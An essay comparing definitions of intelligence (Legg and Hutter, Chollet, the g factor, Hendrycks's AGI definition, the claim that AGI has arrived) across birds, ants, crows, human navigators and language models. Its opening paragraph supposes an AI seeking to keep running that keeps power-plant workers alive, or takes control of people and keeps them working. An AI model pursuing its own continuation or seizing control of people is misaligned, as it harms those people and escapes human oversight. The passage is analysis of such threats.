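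Missing bodily skills matter most for whether an AI could survive without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient" AI, which could run the mines, factories and power plants it depends on if every human died. That would require robots that can repair machinery in places nobody prepared for them. Until such robots exist, an AI with the goal of continuing to run would have a reason to keep alive the people who maintain its power supply. This dependence would not protect people from an accident, or from an AI that took control of them and kept them working.

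## How definitions of intelligence rank the cases

A warbler, a desert ant, a New Caledonian crow, a Carolinian navigator and a language model are good at very different things, so it may be hard to say which is the most intelligent. Researchers have proposed several definitions of intelligence that are precise enough to try applying to all five.

### Achieving goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence had in common. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this into a formula:

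Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It could be a game of chess or a flight to Africa.
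- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts for about a thousandth as much.
- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor). Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody writing an intelligence test would accept it.

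Specialists do badly on this measure. The chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward in one environment, which has a tiny weight because it is complex, and almost no reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that a very simple learner, which only records which actions have earned rewards, would score higher. A young warbler following its inherited programme seems to be a specialist much like Deep Blue. A crow should score higher than the warbler, because it can learn what works in many small tasks. Legg and Hutter aren't sure how humans would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

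An ant doesn't score higher on Legg and Hutter's formula for doing so much with a tenth of a milligram of brain, though people sometimes admire it for this. Legg and Hutter say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

Nobody can calculate these agents' exact scores, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. That may work for software, but to test a warbler, someone would have to turn many random programs into situations the bird could perceive, with rewards it wanted.

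They would also have to decide where the warbler ends and its environment begins. Suppose the task is to fly home under cloud. If the agent is the whole bird, it can detect the magnetic field, while a person sees only grey sky. If the agent is just the rule for choosing actions, and the environment gives both the bird and the person a compass reading, the bird loses part of its advantage. The formula works either way, so it doesn't determine whether a sense organ is part of an animal's intelligence.

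### How the weights choose the winner

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weight given to each task. Suppose there are only two tasks, homing over the sea without instruments and solving a new puzzle. The bird scores 0.9 on homing and 0.1 on the puzzle, and the person scores 0.2 and 0.9.

| Weight on homing | Weight on the puzzle | Bird | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
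| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The bird ranks higher whenever homing gets more than 8/15 of the weight, or about 53 per cent. The ranking can therefore change without any change in either one's abilities.

Legg and Hutter don't choose their weights by hand, but the ranking then depends on the length of the shortest program for each task. If the program for the homing task is one bit longer than the program for the puzzle, homing gets a third of the weight and the person ranks higher, but if it is one bit shorter, homing gets two thirds and the bird ranks higher.

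The length of a program depends on its language, which in the formula is that of a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes the length of the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. A few hundred bits add little to the length of a billion-bit program, but each one can double or halve a weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

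Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how serious the problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they proved that for any rule of behaviour a computer could follow, there is a reference machine on which that rule scores close to the highest possible. Even an agent that does nothing can score near the top. They chose a machine that gives most of the weight to a world where any departure from the rule brings zero reward for ever. Someone could use the same method to give a near-perfect score to a warbler's inherited routine, provided that a computer could follow it.

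Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to pick out the natural ones. Researchers could agree on one simple machine, which would make the formula's rankings consistent. But those rankings would depend partly on a convention, and Legg and Hutter had hoped to measure intelligence without relying on any culture's or species' point of view.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. The world in which warblers and people have to survive, with its weather, predators and drifting magnetic field, probably takes a great many bits to describe, so it would count for almost nothing compared with toy worlds that take only a few.

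### Learning new skills efficiently

A high score can also come from extensive built-in knowledge or practice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system started with (its priors), how much practice it has had, and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) roughly calculates this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required.

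Chollet's reason is that a developer can give a system skill without intelligence, either by writing the solution into it or by training it on a huge number of examples. When a programmer works out how to solve a puzzle and writes a program that does it, the intelligence is the programmer's, because the program only carries out a method the programmer found.

A bird on its first migration has skills built in by evolution rather than by a programmer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a young bird inherits enough to score 0.8 at homing and improves to 0.9 with practice, while an apprentice navigator starts at 0 and reaches 0.6 after the same amount of practice. The bird is still better at homing, but the apprentice has shown more intelligence on Chollet's definition, having gained 0.6 to the bird's 0.1.

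The definition doesn't discount everything a migrant does, since an adult starling that corrects its course is using something it learned. Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developer. The reed warblers that Packmor and colleagues tested faced a combination of magnetic values found nowhere on Earth, so neither the birds nor, presumably, their recent ancestors had encountered it. Their sensible response is a small example of intelligence in Chollet's sense, though only within one kind of task. The crows that learned to combine sticks and stones within a few dozen trials are a better example, because the apparatus was so unlike anything in the wild.

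Chollet thinks humans also inherit a good deal of knowledge, which complicates the comparison. He proposes testing machines on tasks that assume only what people are born with: ideas about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry, including a readiness to navigate. He says people can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. They also solve spatial puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet links this to brain systems that evolved for two-dimensional navigation, so some of our skill at abstract puzzles may depend on those older systems.

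A test built this way lets people use their inherited sense of geometry but doesn't let a warbler use its inherited compass. Chollet defends this choice because he thinks any measure needs a particular range of tasks, and human tasks are the only range we can assess at present. That seems reasonable for someone building AI for people to use, but it means his definition can rank a warbler below a human only at learning the sorts of things humans do.

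The language model is the hardest of the five to place. In 2019 Chollet thought that deep-learning systems could handle only situations close to those in their training. That view is hard to maintain for the best systems now that the latest models have succeeded at games without instructions. However, the scores for those games count only the moves a model makes while playing, and its earlier training on enormous amounts of text should count too. How heavily that training should count against the model is unclear, since a human player also benefits from years of experience and a long evolutionary history.

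*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. An old navigator who no longer learns quickly but can still bring a canoe through a storm seems intelligent in some sense. Chollet could agree, because he offers his definition as useful for AI research and allows that others may be valid elsewhere.

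### The general factor in humans

Psychologists have a measure of general intelligence, but only for people. Spearman proposed this general factor, *g*, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the simplest version, a person's score on a test is their *g*, multiplied by how strongly that test depends on it, plus a part specific to the test. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the leading modern version, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

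Because *g* comes from differences among people, an ability that everyone has to the same degree can't contribute to it. If everybody gets full marks for crossing a cluttered room, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. But comparisons between species or with robots have to include such abilities, because many of the largest differences are in them.

The correlations might not hold outside our species either. Chollet compares *g* with physical fitness. People who do well at running, swimming and sit-ups would tend to do well at other sports, so researchers could calculate a general fitness factor, but it wouldn't predict how a person would cope on Venus. And while people who swim fast may also tend to run fast, a tuna swims fast but can't run.

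Machines have broken the pattern since the 1960s, when a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A person who could do that would probably be good at other kinds of reasoning too, but the program could do nothing else. Researchers might well find a general factor in the scores of many language models, but it would describe how the models differ from each other, perhaps because some are larger or have had more training. It wouldn't put them on a human scale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without drawing on research into human intelligence.

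### Definitions of AGI based on humans

Many definitions of AGI, including Google DeepMind's, use human ability as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) more specifically requires an AGI to match or surpass a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its proficiency in them. The paper takes the abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, tests AI systems with versions of the tests that psychologists give people, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 per cent.

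Hendrycks and colleagues leave out most bodily abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they drop six abilities that the paper calls physical or sensory, out of the theory's 16 broad abilities. The six include smell, touch, a sense of the body's own movement, and the speed and control of physical actions. The sixth seems to be specialised knowledge, which isn't physical. They keep vision and hearing, but navigation isn't one of the theory's 16 abilities.

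A warbler would therefore score close to zero on this test, and learning to load a dishwasher would barely raise a robot's score. The test is sensible for judging software that will do office work. But a system could score 100 per cent and still be unable to do kitchen work, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI matches human competence as a whole.

The words "well-educated" in Hendrycks's standard also favor people with schooling, as does the theory's list, which includes reading, writing and mathematical knowledge that people mostly learn at school. Gladwin expected the islanders of Puluwat to do badly on a standard intelligence test, and a master navigator with little schooling might well fall short of Hendrycks's standard. A language model has nearly the opposite profile. Chollet would leave out abilities such as reading and writing, because he wants to know how well a system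 can acquire new skills.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems tested in 2025 fell short mainly because their abilities were uneven. They had a great deal of knowledge but were very poor at storing new long-term memories. The paper also recommends that researchers disclose how they chose the tests, the weights and the pass mark, since the theory of human abilities doesn't determine any of these for machines.

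How to combine the scores is one such choice. Suppose a system gets 100 per cent on nine equally weighted abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its ordinary average is 90 per cent, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* recalculates AGI scores with a range of formulas that differ in how heavily they penalise weak spots. A severe penalty makes sense if every ability is essential. But Henry M. couldn't retain new facts after his operation, so he would have done terribly at storing memories, and it would be strange to conclude that he had no general intelligence.

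### The claim that AGI has arrived

Early in 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their commentary. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that there is no exact threshold, but say that we can still recognise clear cases, such as humans having general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacking it.

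Chen and his co-authors mainly argue that refusing to credit language models with general intelligence would hold them to an unfairly higher standard than we hold people to. We judge that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Language models now perform some tasks as well as human experts, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

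They also reply to the objection that general intelligence needs a body. They think people would regard an alien that communicated only by radio as intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They therefore see the demand for a body as a human-centred bias that people apply only to AI.

Readers of Daily Nous were mostly unconvinced by the commentary. Daniel Story pointed out that it defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it biased to include the human ability to control movement. One could reply that movement isn't a *cognitive* task. But a Carolinian navigator who feels a swell through the canoe and corrects the course is perceiving, judging and moving at once, and it is hard to say which part isn't cognitive.

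Will Conner objected that the alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. He added that Hawking had a body and responded to his surroundings throughout his life. Like the children with spinal muscular atrophy, then, Hawking isn't an example of a mind without a body.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against inferring intelligence from behaviour. An enormous table of answers to every possible question could in principle give all the right replies, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that it matters how a system produces its answers, and that we know language models produce theirs very differently from people. His example shows that good answers can't be the definition of intelligence, but they can still be evidence for it, especially when a system handles games it has never seen, because it is unlikely to have stored the answers.

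Another dispute is whether language models are less intelligent because they need far more text than a child does to learn a language. Chen and his co-authors reply that someone who takes ten years to master chess is just as good a player as someone who takes one. That is true, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge and practised at the same rate. Whether AGI has arrived therefore depends partly on whether intelligence is what a system can do or how efficiently it learned to do it.

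### The five agents side by side

Nobody has run most of the tests, so the table gives rough estimates of how each agent would rank under the three definitions that could, in principle, apply to all of them.

| Agent | Goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Efficient learning (Chollet) | Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | Low, because its best skill is so specialised | Low for the inherited route, higher for what it learns | Close to zero |
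| Desert ant | Low | Low, since it inherits its method of path integration | Close to zero |
| Crow | Higher than the warbler or the ant | Higher, from learning new tasks in a few dozen trials | Very low |
| Human navigator | Probably high | High | High in reasoning and memory, lower without schooling |
| Language model | Probably high, if the tasks arrive as text or code | Disputed, because of its vast training | High in knowledge, with serious gaps in 2025 |

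The crow ranks above the ant on all three, and the navigator ranks above the crow. The order of the navigator and the language model is much less stable, because it depends on how much schooling should count, how to treat the model's training, and whether the tasks arrive in a form the model can read.

### Intelligence without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, would expect this sort of instability. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they argue that reducing it to one number requires arbitrary choices. One person could list types of task, weight them, measure performance and calculate a score, and someone else could build an equally plausible model that gave a very different result.

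In their view, a system's generality depends on how many goals it can achieve and in how many environments, but there are many ways to count these. They point out that humans would also fail in most places, such as the deep sea or the centre of a star. Calling a computer running a language model stupid because it fails in a desert without power would be about as unfair as a dolphin judging humans by their echolocation.

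One account calls human-like thinking "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. So we can't infer much about an AI's other abilities from one silly mistake or a high IQ score. On this account, a language model that solves new games but loses track of the view from a doorway shows the unevenness we should expect from a system so different from us.

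Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a single scale is convincing when the things being compared have different strengths, as in the two-task example. It is weaker when nearly every plausible weighting gives the same answer. They say, for instance, that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any reasonable measure. In the two-task example, the person would always win if everyone agreed that homing should get between 10 and 40 per cent of the weight, but there would be no overall winner if they agreed only on a range of 10 to 70 per cent. Some rankings can hold despite disagreement about the weights, but a ranking of warblers and humans won't unless people narrow the range first.

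### A label that humans apply

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam go further. They argue that intelligence is a label people put on a mixture of traits that helped our ancestors survive, such as planning, toolmaking and communication, rather than a single thing in nature. Because these traits usually occur together in humans, we treat them as one quality and then look for it in animals and machines. Desmond and Haslam therefore think the search for AGI is misguided.

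They suggest that we notice intelligence when somebody solves a problem in a way we didn't expect. A ground squirrel that chews shed rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its fur seems clever. The same squirrel seems stupid when it freezes in front of a car, although keeping still normally protects it from predators. Once we understand how an animal or a machine does something, the surprise fades and we stop calling it intelligent.

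This describes the usual reaction to the warbler rather well. Its journey sounds brilliant until someone explains that a young bird may be flying in one inherited direction and then another. Learning how etak works, by contrast, is likely to make a Carolinian navigator seem more intelligent, because the explanation includes memory, inference and adjustment to new conditions. So people seem to care how the agent got its result as well as whether it surprises them, which is closer to Chollet's and Maudlin's views.

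Comparison is also possible when a label reflects human interests. Whether a plant is a weed depends on what gardeners want, but a gardener can still count the dandelions in a lawn. Similarly, we can choose to care about planning or learning because humans rely on them, then measure how well a crow or a language model does either. Desmond and Haslam are right that we would learn little from a low result about how well the crow is suited to its own life. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* adds that tests of animals often favour human strengths, so a low result may not even be a fair measure of the intended ability.

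### Whether "human-level" is still usable

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people stop counting skills such as chess once machines master them. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh superhuman arithmetic against poor eyesight. It may be unprincipled because it favours whatever humans happen to do well.

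The phrase can be vague and still be useful. We use "tall" for clear cases even though it has no exact threshold, and Chen and his co-authors use "generally intelligent" the same way. But height is one dimension, so we know what would make a person taller. With intelligence, two people can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it has reached human level, because they weight its abilities differently. Such disagreement is likely for any system with abilities as uneven as a language model's.

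The phrase is much more useful when the speaker specifies which tasks, people and aids are involved, and whether the system must match those people on every task or only on average. Researchers can check whether a system is "as good as a typical untrained person at these 135 games, while keeping its own notes". They can also check whether it is "able to replace a junior accountant", if somebody lists what the accountant does. Neither claim requires a single scale of intelligence, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept both.

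Desmond and Haslam's account also leaves room for such claims. Human tasks are a sensible standard for judging whether a machine could take over human work, but they make little sense for judging whether a warbler has fallen short, since warblers never had to do them.

Being specific would also clear up some of the argument about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the systems tested in 2025 fall short if AGI means matching a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities. Chen and his co-authors require only that a system can do almost all cognitive tasks, and they don't count control of the body. The two sides could therefore agree about everything a particular model can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.
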